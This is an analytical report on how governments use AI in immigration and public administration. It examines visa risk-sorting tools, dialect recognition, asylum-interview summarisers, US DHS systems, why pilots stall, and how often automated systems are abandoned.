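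Some councils had already given up a related tool, commercial software that sorted new claims for housing benefit and help with council tax by risk. The risk level determined how much evidence each claimant had to provide. Redden and colleagues found that several councils stopped using the software between 2013 and 2020. The councils had not needed the department's permission, and they could simply ask every claimant for the same documents instead.

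## How do immigration agencies use AI?

Immigration agencies sort applications by risk, much as British councils sorted benefit claims. They also use software to check who people are or where they come from, and more recently to summarise case files. Errors are harder to discover because the people affected are foreigners, often still abroad.

### Sorting visa applications

In 2015 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, introduced a "streaming tool" for visa applications. An assistant entered each application, and the tool put it through yes-or-no questions based on data about past immigration abuse, then rated it green, amber or red. An officer then decided the application. ICIBI, the independent inspector of the UK immigration system, described this process in its 2017 report *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*.

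The rating set how much time officers had. These are the inspector's figures for visit visas decided in Croydon:

| Rating | Decisions expected per officer per day | Applications, January and February 2017 | Visas granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 75 | 13,560 | 96% |
| Amber | 35 | 3,662 | 81% |
| Red | 25 | 6,421 | 49% |

Agreeing with the tool was the easier choice for officers. In a seven-and-a-half-hour day, they had six minutes for each green application and 18 for each red one. They also had to justify approving a red application to someone more senior. Outside general quality checks, managers did not have to review decisions that matched the rating.

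The gap in grant rates does not prove that officers followed the ratings, because a good tool would also give red ratings to weaker applications. Hiding the ratings from officers, as DWP does when its model refers requests for benefit advances, would have helped separate the two effects.

The Home Office kept a list of suspect nationalities, and its streaming tool automatically rated applicants from those countries red, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020). For everyone else, nationality could still count alongside other factors. Officials could add a nationality to the list if it had many "adverse events", which included overstaying, illegal work and refused visa applications. A red rating made refusal more likely, and refusals helped to keep the nationality on the list.

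Suppose two countries each send 1,000 equally deserving applicants, and only the first country is on the list. If the ratings alone caused the gap between Croydon's grant rates for red-rated and green-rated applicants, officers would refuse about 514 people from the first country and 36 from the second. At the next review, officials would count those refusals as evidence against the first country. The real effect was probably smaller, since some of the gap must reflect differences between applicants. Officials could have produced the same loop without machine learning, using a paper list and a tally of refusals.

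The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court with help from Foxglove, a legal non-profit. They argued that it discriminated by race, which in British equality law includes nationality, and that the loop made it irrational. The Home Office denied that the tool was discriminatory but agreed, before a hearing, to stop using it from 7 August 2020, and no judge ruled on the question. The inspector had warned three years earlier that the tool could become "a de facto decision-making tool". Managers later acknowledged that the pandemic, when few people were applying to travel, had been a convenient time to replace it.

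### What replaced the streaming tool

At first, staff checked four criteria by hand: recent travel to certain countries, the cost of the trip relative to income, two years of steady employment, and a planned stay of under a month. Applicants who met at least three went to junior officials as "non-complex" cases. In October 2021, less than 15 months after the withdrawal, the Home Office brought back a list of nationalities for closer examination. The next month it introduced software called the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS), according to ICIBI's *An inspection of visit visa operations* (2023).

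CARS compares each application with risk profiles, most of which combine a nationality with other characteristics. One example in the Home Office's guidance is first-time travellers from a listed country who work for a particular employer, because earlier applicants like them had submitted forged bank statements. Matching applications go to more senior officials as "complex" cases. Equality law allows a minister to authorise closer scrutiny by nationality, and the Home Office relies on such an authorisation. It also had one for the old tool, so the 2020 case would have tested how far an authorisation protects the department.

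CARS, which replaced the streaming tool, seems fairer. One manager comparing the two said, "Under the old system, red was refuse and green was issue." Inspectors sampled 100 applications and found one that CARS had routed wrongly and three more that staff should have moved afterwards. In 81 of the 100, they were completely satisfied that the routing had not influenced the decision.

Some profiles were still very broad. One covered everyone of a certain nationality who applied for a six-month visa at a particular centre, on the grounds that about 6% of those who matched it had claimed asylum after getting a visa. The other 94% also faced longer waits. Five of the equality assessments behind the profiles cited Wikipedia for statistics.

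The feedback loop has narrowed but still exists. According to ICIBI's *An inspection of overstayers* (2026), the profiles draw on two main datasets: asylum claims by people who had been given visas, and refusals for false statements or documents. A forged bank statement is much better evidence than an ordinary refusal. But officials check complex applications more closely, so they will find more forgeries among the nationalities they already suspect, even if forgery is equally common elsewhere.

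Use of CARS has also grown. At the end of 2022, 41 profiles sent visit applications to the complex queue, and by mid-2025 a manager said there were over 200 visit profiles. From January 2024 to June 2025, the software routed 896,185 of about 4.2 million visit applications (21%) as complex. The Home Office now also uses it for student and family visas, and was considering it for work visas.

Canada's immigration department uses machine learning to identify routine visitor visa applications and approve their eligibility, which means that the applicant appears to be a genuine visitor who can pay for the trip. An officer then checks for criminal or security problems and makes the final decision. All other applications go to an officer for a full assessment, and the system cannot refuse anyone. The department derived some of the system's rules from past decisions, and officers wrote others. It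 began testing the system in 2018 on online applications from China and India, and in January 2022 extended it to all visitor visa applications from abroad.

This design rules out automated refusals, but bias is still possible. If officers used to approve some nationalities too rarely, rules learned from their decisions will place fewer of those applicants in the fast queue. Those left out will wait longer and face more questions. The department says that some applicants get an eligibility decision up to 87% faster, but this figure does not measure how waiting times have changed for everyone else.

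### Checking identity and origin

The most routine identity check is a database search. Nearly all applicants for a UK visa give fingerprints, which the Home Office compares with police records and with its own records of earlier contact with the immigration system. An officer cannot decide the case until the police check is back. A match means only that two sets of prints probably belong to the same person, and officials can check whether the older record matters.

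Estimating where someone comes from is much harder. Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees has used dialect recognition since 2017 for asylum seekers without valid identity papers. The applicant speaks into a telephone for a couple of minutes, usually describing a picture. The software compares the recording with speech samples and gives a percentage for each likely dialect. The result goes into the case file, and the interviewer can ask the applicant about it if it does not match the country they named.

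The German authorities initially put the software's error rate at about 20%, and later at about 15% for the main Arabic dialects. Suppose 1,000 people take the test and 100 of them have named the wrong country. If the software is wrong 15% of the time for both groups, it will contradict the accounts of 135 of the 900 truthful people and 85 of the other 100. About six in ten of the people it contradicts would be telling the truth.

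Even a perfect dialect test would be weak evidence of nationality. People speak Levantine Arabic in Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and the Palestinian territories, and many Syrian Kurds grow up with another language. People also adapt their speech to their listener or pick up a new accent in exile. Linguists warned about such problems in 2004, in guidelines on language analysis in asylum cases, before the software existed. The agency describes the result as one piece of evidence among several, and the harm from an error depends on whether interviewers treat it that way. A caseworker who already doubts an applicant may be swayed by an 80% score for the "wrong" dialect.

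### Summarising asylum interviews

Britain's Home Office tested two AI tools to reduce the reading in asylum cases, where an interview transcript can be 50 pages or longer. One uses a language model to summarise the transcript, and the other is a chat assistant that finds and summarises the department's notes on conditions in the applicant's country.

The UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared 334 cases logged by staff in two units who had an AI summarising tool against 95 logged by a group without it. Staff with the tool spent an average of 23 minutes less reviewing transcripts, a 32% reduction. In a separate trial, an AI search assistant saved 37 minutes per case. Internal quality checks on a sample of decisions found similar results with and without the tools.

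Specialists checked every summary before caseworkers saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The time savings and steady quality therefore apply only to summaries that passed this check. The pilot did not measure whether caseworkers would notice a bad summary, which matters most once the checks stop. Its time figures were self-reported and came from units that were available to take part. The finding that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries comes from a survey that 26 people answered.

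The search assistant went to all asylum decision-makers in July 2025 and the summarising tool in April 2026, about 18 months after its pilot ended. The specialists now check only a small sample of summaries. Of 203 checked since the rollout, 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed, according to figures that the department released under freedom-of-information law and Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, stresses that this failure rate is higher than in the pilot.

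The two rates are not directly comparable because the specialists now use a different marking form. They rechecked 56 summaries that had failed or raised concerns, and 30 failed again, which gives a more cautious failure rate of about 15%, still above the pilot's 9%. This may also be too low, because a summary can score poorly for leaving out the most important facts and still pass.

Illingworth and the Open Rights Group both estimate the share of summaries checked at about 0.3%. The estimate is based on an average of 17,515 cases a month because the Home Office has not published the number of summaries.

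Alex Norris, then the responsible minister, told Parliament in April 2026 that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim (Norris (2026), in *Asylum*). Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes were spent reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces that reading. This is partly right, but a summary can also make the transcript quicker to read. Some users described it as a refresher, and people read faster when they already know the outline of a story. However, the summaries in the pilot did not point to the relevant passages, so a caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search for its source. Nobody has published how much of the transcript caseworkers still read.

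Applicants would be the best people to spot an omission in an AI summary. But *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) reports that the Home Office does not tell them it has used AI on their claims, and that they cannot see or correct the summary. In March 2026 a legal opinion for the Open Rights Group concluded that the use of the tools is probably unlawful, and the group says this opens the way for applicants to challenge decisions. No court has ruled on the tools. The group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions and chose its lawyers' question with that aim, though its figures come from ministers and officials.

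### What the United States discloses

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) listed more than 200 AI use cases in its 2025 inventory. That inventory grew along with the federal total. Three DHS agencies do most of the immigration work: Customs and Border Protection (CBP) at the border, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) inside the country, and Citizenship and Immigration Services, which decides applications for benefits such as asylum, residence and citizenship.

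AI tools for immigration benefits mostly help with paperwork and fraud checks. Citizenship and Immigration Services has listed software that labels pages of evidence in electronic files so officers can find documents faster. It has also listed software that compares the written accounts in asylum applications to find copied passages. Copying can be a sign of fraud, but honest applicants may also share wording if they used the same adviser or translator.

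The enforcement tools have more direct consequences. ICE uses a tool from the data company Palantir to summarise and sort tips from the public. It has also used a model to score how likely people are to abscond while under supervision, and officers can consider this score when deciding how closely to monitor them. Agents use a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to scan a person's face or fingerprints in the street and search government databases for a match. CBP and ICE began using the app in May 2025.

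The safeguards lagged behind the app's use. In the inventory published in January 2026, when agents had been scanning faces for eight months, CBP reported that it had sufficient monitoring for the app, while ICE reported that its monitoring and its assessment of the app's effects were still in progress. OMB had given agencies until April 2026 to put the minimum safeguards for high-impact AI in place, so ICE was not necessarily in breach. The department's inspector general had concluded in January 2025 that DHS had made progress in governing AI but needed to do more to ensure appropriate use. In March 2025, DHS cut most of the staff of its civil rights office, which investigated complaints from the public.

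An inventory entry lists a tool's purpose and the status of its safeguards, but not how often a face match is wrong or how many people agents detained because of a match. Face recognition tends to make more errors with poor images, and a photo taken in the street is usually worse than one taken at a passport desk.

### Why so few failures come to light

Immigration agencies, like tax authorities, have good reason to hide what triggers closer checks, but they keep much more than that secret. In June 2026 the information regulator ruled that the Home Office could withhold information about its evaluation of the asylum pilots under exemptions for policy-making and confidential information (ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026)). The Open Rights Group reports that officials routinely cite national security to refuse or redact requests about AI at the border (Open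 Rights Group's *New report*). Neither asylum tool is on the public register of algorithms. According to Illingworth, the courts, the prosecution service and the schools inspectorate have all registered similar summarising tools, and the Home Office says it is completing its records retrospectively.

Applicants also find it hard to challenge decisions in court. Most people refused a UK visit visa have no right of appeal and can only apply again or seek judicial review, which is expensive. US courts almost never review a consular officer's refusal of a visa. In Canada, applicants need the Federal Court's permission to bring a case. In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), an applicant for a work permit objected to the software that officers used to process his file. The court answered that an officer had made the decision. The software did not use machine learning, but any agency that leaves the final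 decision to a person could make the same argument.

A refused visitor, unlike someone billed for a welfare debt, gets a letter about doubtful finances or intentions, with no sign that software had sent the case to a queue for closer scrutiny. So the challenge to the streaming tool came from a charity.

Immigration agencies learn little from their mistakes because nobody finds out whether a refused visitor would have gone home on time. The Home Office does not reliably know whether even the people it lets in leave on time. It has no estimate of the number of overstayers, has not published its exit-check data since 2020, and leaves overstaying out of the CARS profiles because it considers the data too unreliable.

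The small number of known cancellations is weak evidence that immigration systems rarely fail, because outsiders may uncover a smaller share of failures in immigration than in welfare. If ten welfare systems and ten immigration systems were all faulty, and outsiders uncovered half of the welfare failures and a fifth of the immigration failures, the public would hear of five in welfare and two in immigration. Outsiders who have looked closely at immigration systems have usually found problems, but campaigners and inspectors choose targets they already suspect, so these cases don't show how often such systems fail. Some systems probably do their job. In Croydon, staff found 80 to 100 forgeries in one week among applications that CARS had sent for extra checks, more than before CARS was introduced. To learn whether the software or the extra checking caused the increase, the Home Office would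 have to give the same checks to a random sample of the applications that CARS classes as routine.

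## Why do so many pilots stall?

The Home Office took about 18 months to move its asylum summariser into general use after a pilot it considered successful. Many pilots never get that far. In *Use of AI in Government* (2025), the MPs on the Public Accounts Committee, which examines British public spending, found "little evidence of successful adoption at scale". About a year and a half earlier, 70% of surveyed government bodies were piloting or planning AI.

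However, a large stock of unfinished projects does not prove that pilots stall. Suppose the number of projects ever started grows by 50% a year, roughly the US federal rate excluding NASA, and every project takes exactly two years to reach routine use. Only projects started at least two years ago are in routine use, and they make up 1 ÷ 1.5², or 44%, of the total. The other 56% are unfinished, although none has stalled. In the 2025 US inventory, nearly 60% of entries with a stated stage were pilots or earlier, a share that could arise even if hardly any projects had stalled.

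Tracking individual projects gives better evidence. Only about a third of the Brazilian court projects that had apparently not reached production in 2023 did so within a year. In the *Government AI Landscape Analysis* (2026), staff at the civic technology non-profit Code for America rated the 50 US states and Washington, D.C. on a four-step scale from "early" to "advanced". Nearly every state had launched a pilot, but 26 of the 51 jurisdictions got the lowest rating for putting AI into routine operation, and none got the highest. Twenty-eight scored lower on this than on piloting, and none scored higher. The staff worked mainly from public documents, which probably record launches better than daily use.

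A pilot is easier to run than a routine service because its staff can work around problems. They can use a copy of the data, pick keen volunteers and have specialists check every output, as the Home Office did with its summaries. Routine use needs live data, ordinary staff, a contract and annual funding.

### Old data in old systems

In a National Audit Office survey of 87 British bodies, 62% named access to good data as a barrier to AI. For a trial, an analyst can export last year's records and tidy them by hand. But once the tool is in regular use, it has to get data from the caseworkers' system, which may be too old to share it with another program. Moving the records to a newer system is also risky, as Michigan found when it converted old unemployment files for MiDAS.

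Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated that 28% of central government systems were "legacy" in 2024, a term it used for products that are no longer supported by the supplier, impossible to update, too expensive to keep or too risky. The Public Accounts Committee reported that officials had rated 72 systems as the most dangerous and that 21 of those still had no money for repairs.

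The 28% is a rough figure. In May 2026 DSIT told MPs that it could not use its 2024 data to rank old systems by priority because the data were incomplete and out of date (summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026)). According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), DSIT had suspended the reporting scheme in 2025 because it burdened departments. The UK government's *Updated definition of legacy IT* now emphasises burden and risk, so the next estimate may not be comparable.

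It is also unclear how many AI projects these old systems delay. A tool that reads benefit records has to connect to them, but a drafting assistant may not. In Code for America's ratings, technical infrastructure was a better predictor than leadership or training of how far a state had got with implementing AI and measuring its impact. This is consistent with old systems being a serious obstacle, but the same team rated both the states' infrastructure and their progress.

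### Approval, contracts and money

US agencies put AI products through security checks designed for software that seldom changes. FedRAMP, the federal approval scheme for cloud services, requires one large package of evidence at the start. Each agency also assesses a system once before granting it an "authority to operate", and a major change usually triggers a new assessment. An agency can therefore face another wait when a supplier replaces its model.

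Asking the public for feedback can take even longer. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, agencies need OMB's approval for some surveys and forms, and getting it can take six to nine months. A three-month chatbot trial could end before the agency is allowed to send users a questionnaire. Brookings took these examples from replies to a White House request about rules that hold AI back, so they come from people who were asked to identify problems. The government is already testing a faster version of FedRAMP.

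Buying is slow for a similar reason. DSIT's review found that government purchasing had not adapted to a market where suppliers sell subscriptions instead of one-off products and a few large companies dominate. A department can often try a tool on a small or discounted contract, but a full rollout may need a tender, and the product may have changed by the time the tender ends.

Budgeting starts even earlier. US agencies begin a year and a half before the financial year, so officials planning the year that began in October 2023 started in about April 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Congress set up the Technology Modernization Fund partly to get round this, and the fund has paid for more than 60 projects at 34 agencies. But applicants have to write detailed plans covering several years, and they generally have to repay the money from later savings or budgets, which is hard to promise for a tool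 nobody has yet used at scale. In Britain, DSIT told the committee that departments had too often taken money already granted for repairing old systems and moved it to other things.

### Law and staff

A pilot can also postpone legal questions. OMB exempts small, time-limited pilots from its minimum safeguards for high-impact AI, so agencies don't have to meet them until deployment. In Austria, the regulator objected to the scoring of job seekers only after testing, a few months before the planned launch. We can't tell from a single case how common legal obstacles are.

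In the survey, 70% of British bodies said that difficulty recruiting and keeping people with AI skills was a barrier, an even more common complaint than data. In 2024 about half the jobs advertised in civil service digital and data campaigns stayed unfilled, and government technical architects earned about £30,000 a year less than those in the private sector. Brazilian courts that started no AI projects that year also often blamed a lack of specialists.

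In the United States, Brookings found more than 56,000 federal listings for technical jobs since 2016, of which just under 3% mentioned AI. The share rose from none in 2016 to about 8% in 2024, when agencies posted 318 such listings. Hiring then fell, and from the start of 2025 to spring 2026 agencies advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. These counts somewhat understate the supply of skills, since a statistician hired through an advert that doesn't mention AI can still build a fraud model. Some listings for jobs meant to speed up AI adoption didn't mention it either.

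Contractors fill part of the gap. Among inventory entries that name a developer, contractors worked on 72% of the deployed systems but only about half of those not yet deployed. If the deployed projects had also started out evenly split between contractors and in-house teams, contracted projects would have reached routine use at about two and a half times the rate of in-house ones (72 ÷ 28). Brookings suggests that agencies may have recently become better at building their own tools, or that they may be able to build prototypes but not services. The fall in hiring favours the second explanation. However, new coding tools have made prototypes much easier to build, and more than half of all entries don't name a developer.

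Skilled staff can still fail if their managers are unwilling to take the risk. Several technologists who had taken pilots to full scale told Brookings it was very important that a supervisor had explicitly given them room to experiment. Brookings also suspects that the Trump administration made employees more reluctant by linking AI to job cuts.

In *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, Gomes (2026) argues that the main problem is a lack of training. Gomes, a Brazilian official, taught a 20-hour course to staff in two internal control offices in the Federal District, who then used free versions of commercial chatbots. Average processing time fell by 18.2% in one office, from just under 18 days, and by half in the other. These times come from government records, which are more reliable than staff estimates. But there was no comparison office, and Gomes designed the method,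 taught the course and managed both units. The first office had also spent part of the baseline year on an emergency batch of overdue cases, so it might have been faster the next year anyway.

### Late repairs in Britain

DSIT knew about these obstacles. Its most senior official, Sarah Munby, told MPs in January 2025 that AI tools would achieve little unless the government also fixed hiring, buying and funding. Otherwise, she said, "You will not see systemic change" (Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025)). In its report two months later, the committee asked for action on all three, and DSIT set dates for it. By 18 May 2026, DSIT had moved most of those dates, according to the summary in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026).

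| What DSIT was to do | Original date | Position in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure what old systems cost | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| Track the money for repairing them | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| Set out a framework for buying AI | January 2026 | September 2026 |
| Get digital skills and reporting into departments' boards and accounts | June 2026 | December 2026 |
| Explain how it would close the skills gap | March 2026 | Done on 11 May |

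DSIT had already postponed the second of these dates once, to May 2026, because it wanted stricter controls on departments that spent the money elsewhere (PublicTechnology's *GDS and Treasury monitor departments to prevent diversion of funding*, 2025). It explained the first date by saying it had needed time to find enough people. It gave the same reason for delaying the collection of better data on old systems from June to the autumn (the UK government's *Understanding our digital systems*).

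These delays are weaker evidence about pilots than they seem, because departments run their own projects and a late framework does not stop them from buying AI. The existing purchasing system gives them access to 598 suppliers. The letters do show that the government was still working out the size of its data, money and staffing problems more than a year after the committee's report. The committee's chair complained that the government's digital roadmap was "short on detail" about how and when it would raise productivity (Public Accounts Committee).

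In a July letter, Mian (2026), by then DSIT's top official, wrote that the government wants digital specialists to make up 10% of the civil service by 2030, up from about 5%. Mian also admitted that "We do not have clear AI demand forecasts", so it is hard to tell whether 10% would be enough.

DSIT no longer exists. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, moved digital government to the culture department and AI to the Cabinet Office and a new prime minister's office. The digital teams had only begun moving from the Cabinet Office to DSIT in 2024. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop expects the change to cause delays and make coordination harder, but concedes that DSIT at first struggled to influence other departments.

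### Are the benefits too small?

Perhaps agencies drop pilots because the tools do not help much. The largest trials of AI in government so far have tested office assistants, and nearly all the published numbers are for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which drafts, summarises and searches inside programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. Australia tested Copilot across its government before the British trials began, and its Digital Transformation Agency published the *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Copilot for Microsoft 365* in October 2024.

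The biggest British trial gave 20,000 employees in 12 organisations a Copilot licence from October to December 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year. The team asked users to choose a range for their daily saving, from under five minutes to over an hour, then averaged the midpoints, counting the top range as 60 minutes. It did not time any work or use a comparison group.

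The 7,115 people who answered were also more active users than the rest. Only 2% of them had never used the tool, while about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If the people who did not answer saved nothing, the average saving would fall from 26 minutes to about nine. The true figure is probably between the two, if users can estimate their savings at all.

The Department for Business and Trade gave out 1,000 M365 Copilot licences, about 70% to volunteers and 30% to randomly chosen staff. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), it asked users to keep a diary for a week, and about 300 returned one. For each task, they recorded how long it took and estimated how long it would have taken without Copilot.

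The evaluators then corrected for waste. If a user threw away the output, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the time spent counted as a loss, which is harsh when the extra task was useful. The correction cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6, and on editing documents from 1.7 hours to 0.4. Copilot still saved 1.3 hours on drafting a document and 0.2 on an email. It saved no time on presentations on average, and scheduling took longer with it than without it.

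The department also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. Those with Copilot summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better. They made slides more than seven minutes faster, but the slides needed correcting, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*. They were slower at data analysis in Excel and did it worse, although diary-keepers had reported saving time on it. Eleven people are far too few to settle anything, but the contradiction is a good reason to distrust the time savings people report in diaries.

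The evaluators found no evidence that the time savings had raised productivity. But the department did not measure its output, so some headlines went too far in reporting that Copilot does not work. The department could have run a better test by comparing the roughly 300 licence holders it had picked at random with staff who were not picked. Instead, participants suggested colleagues for comparison, and the evaluators talked to six of them.

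The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) has the strongest design of the three. From October 2024 to March 2025, 3,549 head-office staff had licences, and the department surveyed 1,716 of them along with 2,535 similar staff who had none. After adjusting for grade, type of job and enthusiasm for AI, it estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. But staff got licences on a first-come, first-served basis or through a colleague's nomination, there was no survey before the trial, and all the results are self-reported.

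| Trial | Licences | Comparison | Saving that staff reported | Work that evaluators observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | 20,000 | None | 26 minutes a day | None |
| Department for Business and Trade | 1,000 | A few colleagues | From 1.3 hours saved to 0.6 hours lost per task | 11 people on set tasks |
| Department for Work and Pensions | 3,549 | 2,535 non-users | 19 minutes a day | None |

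Nineteen minutes is about 4% of a working day. Across all 3,549 users, that adds up to roughly 150 full-time jobs, but no manager can pool that time, because each person has only a few spare minutes scattered through the day. Users in the DWP trial said they spent the time on work they considered more valuable, such as planning. That may well help the department, but it doesn't shorten a queue or reduce a budget.

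To turn the minutes a tool saves into shorter queues, managers would have to change the work, for example by giving each caseworker more cases or moving staff to another task. This last step from pilot to service can fail even when the tool works. The IRS may have this problem if it has too few auditors to act on its model's ranking of tax returns.

Small benefits do not fully explain why pilots stall. Office assistants offer small gains, yet most major US agencies have already given chatbots to large numbers of staff. These tools can skip many of the steps that hold up others. The supplier often already has a contract and security approval, the documents are already in its software, and an assistant that drafts emails needs no new law. The tools are also cheap enough per person that a small gain may be worth having. A tool that reads case files could save much more time, but it has to go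 through every step.

All three British trials tested the late-2024 version of the product, and assistants have improved a great deal since then. Savings could be larger today, but better models would not make self-reported savings more reliable.

### When stopping is the right result

Some pilots ought to stop, because a pilot is meant to test whether a tool is worth having. Amsterdam ended Smart Check because its results were poor, and Britain's welfare department dropped prototypes before using them to decide any claims.

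In May 2026 DSIT announced that it had closed four more: Redbox, which summarised policy papers; Parlex, which searched parliamentary debates; Caddy, a chatbot for advisers at the charity Citizens Advice; and Medguard, a tool for pharmacists. Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, said that several were "superseded by more modern, widely available platforms" and that the teams would move to more urgent work (the Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026)).

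This explanation is believable, even though ministers would rather call a closure a success than a failure. Commercial assistants now do much of what Redbox did. A civil servant who switches to one still uses AI, and may use it more, but Redbox counts as another failed pilot. Brookings makes a similar point about the United States, where a better system may appear before a pilot reaches full scale. A high failure rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean slow adoption.

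DSIT kept Consult, which sorts the public's replies to government consultations. It has handled 38 live consultations in 10 departments and will open to all central departments from 2027 if further testing goes well (the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping*). Officials had already described a tool for this job to MPs in January 2025, so even a favoured project will have taken about two years to become generally available.

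Readers can tell a sensible closure from a stalled project only if there is a record of what the agency hoped for, what it measured and why it stopped. In 2025 the Public Accounts Committee found that the British government had no systematic way of collecting lessons from pilots across departments, though DSIT was testing an online hub for them. Murray promised to share the findings from the closed tools on the hub. In the United States, Code for America gave 29 of 51 governments the lowest rating for measuring the impact of AI.

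Agencies also don't always wait for the evidence before they expand. The Department for Work and Pensions gave all its staff the free version of Copilot in April 2025, the month after its trial ended and nine months before it published the evaluation. Managers may have seen early results, but the trial covered only the paid version, which can search the department's own documents, and left out the jobcentres.

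## How often are systems abandoned, and what stops them?

When the British government closed Redbox and three other AI tools in May 2026, a minister announced the closures and gave reasons. Most closures are not announced. The ones that became public help researchers explain why systems end, but to learn how often they end, researchers need a list that includes the systems that survived.

### Sixty-one endings that became public

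Redden and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab, a research group, collected publicly known cases of governments pausing or cancelling automated decision systems. From February to September 2020 they asked researchers and campaigners for examples. They also searched news reports and official documents by keyword. Their search covered Australia, New Zealand, Canada, the United States, the UK and the rest of Europe, and found 61 cases. Over half concerned policing and justice, and 12 concerned welfare and benefits. The researchers acknowledged that the list might be incomplete, and said they partly wanted to know what was easy to find.

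| Stage at which the system ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| Development | 3 |
| After a pilot | 9 |
| After implementation or use | 31 |
| Banned or suspended in advance | 18 |

Many of the 18 advance bans are decisions by American cities to forbid facial recognition, and the team could not always tell whether the local police had already tried it. Excluding all 18, 31 of the remaining 43 systems (72%) ended after they had gone into use.

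The 72% share is probably far too high for government as a whole, though it fairly describes the endings that outsiders notice. People affected by a system in use can complain, sue or talk to a journalist, but a dropped prototype may be known only to the people who built it.

The team recorded every factor that contributed to each decision, so the counts overlap and add up to 147, or about 2.4 per case. Doubts inside government about whether the system worked came up in 31 cases, criticism or protest by civil society in 26, critical media investigations in 24 and legal action in 19. Officials' own concerns about privacy, fairness or bias played a part in 13. In three cases a company withdrew its product. For example, the facial recognition firm Clearview AI told Canada's privacy regulators during their investigation that it would stop offering its service in Canada.

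The tally does not establish that poor performance is the main reason systems end. It does not identify the deciding factor in each case, and an agency facing a lawsuit may prefer to say that its tool was ineffective. The "legal action" category also covers more than lawsuits, since nine of its 19 cases were city councils passing bans.

The 31 systems that ended after use are more informative about outside pressure. Critical media coverage played a part in 17 of these endings, and a government review or legal challenge in 18. The two groups overlap, but pressure from outside the agency contributed to at least 18 of the 31 endings (58%). The search method favours this result, though, because a disappointing system that an agency quietly switched off was unlikely to get onto a list compiled from news reports and campaigners' memories.

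The team also studied some cases in depth and gave start and end dates for 12 systems. Eight lasted four years or less. The longest-running was PredPol, software that predicts where crimes will happen, which the Los Angeles police used from 2009 to 2020.

This evidence doesn't give a rate of abandonment, because nobody knows how many systems the same governments were running. The 61 cases, spread over many years, would be about one in ten if there were 600 systems and one in a hundred if there were 6,000.

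### Exit rates from official lists

The US inventory of AI use cases does have a denominator, because it also lists the projects that survived.

AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts 1,479 entries in pre-deployment, 440 pilots, 1,040 deployed and 314 retired in OMB's 2025 file, which leaves 338 with no stage. The site is little known, but its total matches OMB's and its retired share matches the roughly 9% FedScoop reported.

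The 9% understates how often projects end. Under OMB's rules, only use cases on the 2024 list can be retired in 2025, and at least 1,478 of the 2025 entries were new. Dividing instead by the 2,133 entries in OMB's 2024 inventory gives a better estimate of the exit rate, almost 15%.

| List | Ended | Listed the year before | Exit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US agencies in the inventory | 314 | 2,133 | 14.7% |
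| Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) | 72 | 229 | 31.4% |
| US agencies without VA | 242 | 1,904 | 12.7% |
| Brazilian courts, projects with an update | 12 | 92 | 13.0% |

If 15% of entries left the list every year, half of any year's entries would be gone after a little over four years. But the rate probably falls as projects age, since the weakest tend to leave early.

New entries outnumbered retired ones by nearly five to one in 2025, so the growth of the inventory hides most of this turnover. VA, which runs health care and benefits for veterans, is the clearest example. Its list grew 60%, from 229 entries to 367. According to MeriTalk, 138 of the 367 were deployed, 21 were pilots, 136 were in pre-deployment and 72 were retired. Nextgov/FCW's *VA's latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* reports 130 deployed systems the year before, so the number in use rose by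 only 6%.

Those two totals are consistent with either a lot of turnover or very little. In 2024, 99 of VA's entries were not in operation, so all 72 retirements could have come from that group. In that case, no deployed system ended and eight started. If VA instead retired entries at the same rate at every stage, about 41 deployed systems ended and 49 started.

One of the 72, MARS, is known to have ended early. It was meant to sort technical complaints about VA's new electronic health record system and pick out those that might affect patient safety. VA listed it as "initiated" in 2024 and as retired a year later.

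### What the rates miss

An agency may remove a system from its AI inventory to correct an error, without abandoning the system. GAO audited the 2022 inventories and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20. Two agencies had listed systems that they later decided were not AI.

Counting replaced systems as abandoned also inflates the rate. MeriTalk reports that VA has given more than 95,000 employees access to VA GPT, a chat assistant for administrative work. It may have made some smaller drafting or summarising projects unnecessary, as commercial assistants did with Redbox. VA would then have retired several use cases while its staff used more AI. Without recorded reasons, outsiders can't tell how many of the 72 were replaced in this way.

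The list also misses endings in other ways. OMB lets agencies report common office uses collectively and drop entries that no longer meet the rules for inclusion. Agencies also sometimes delete entries they should have marked as retired. Systems that were never listed, such as military ones, can end without the list showing it.

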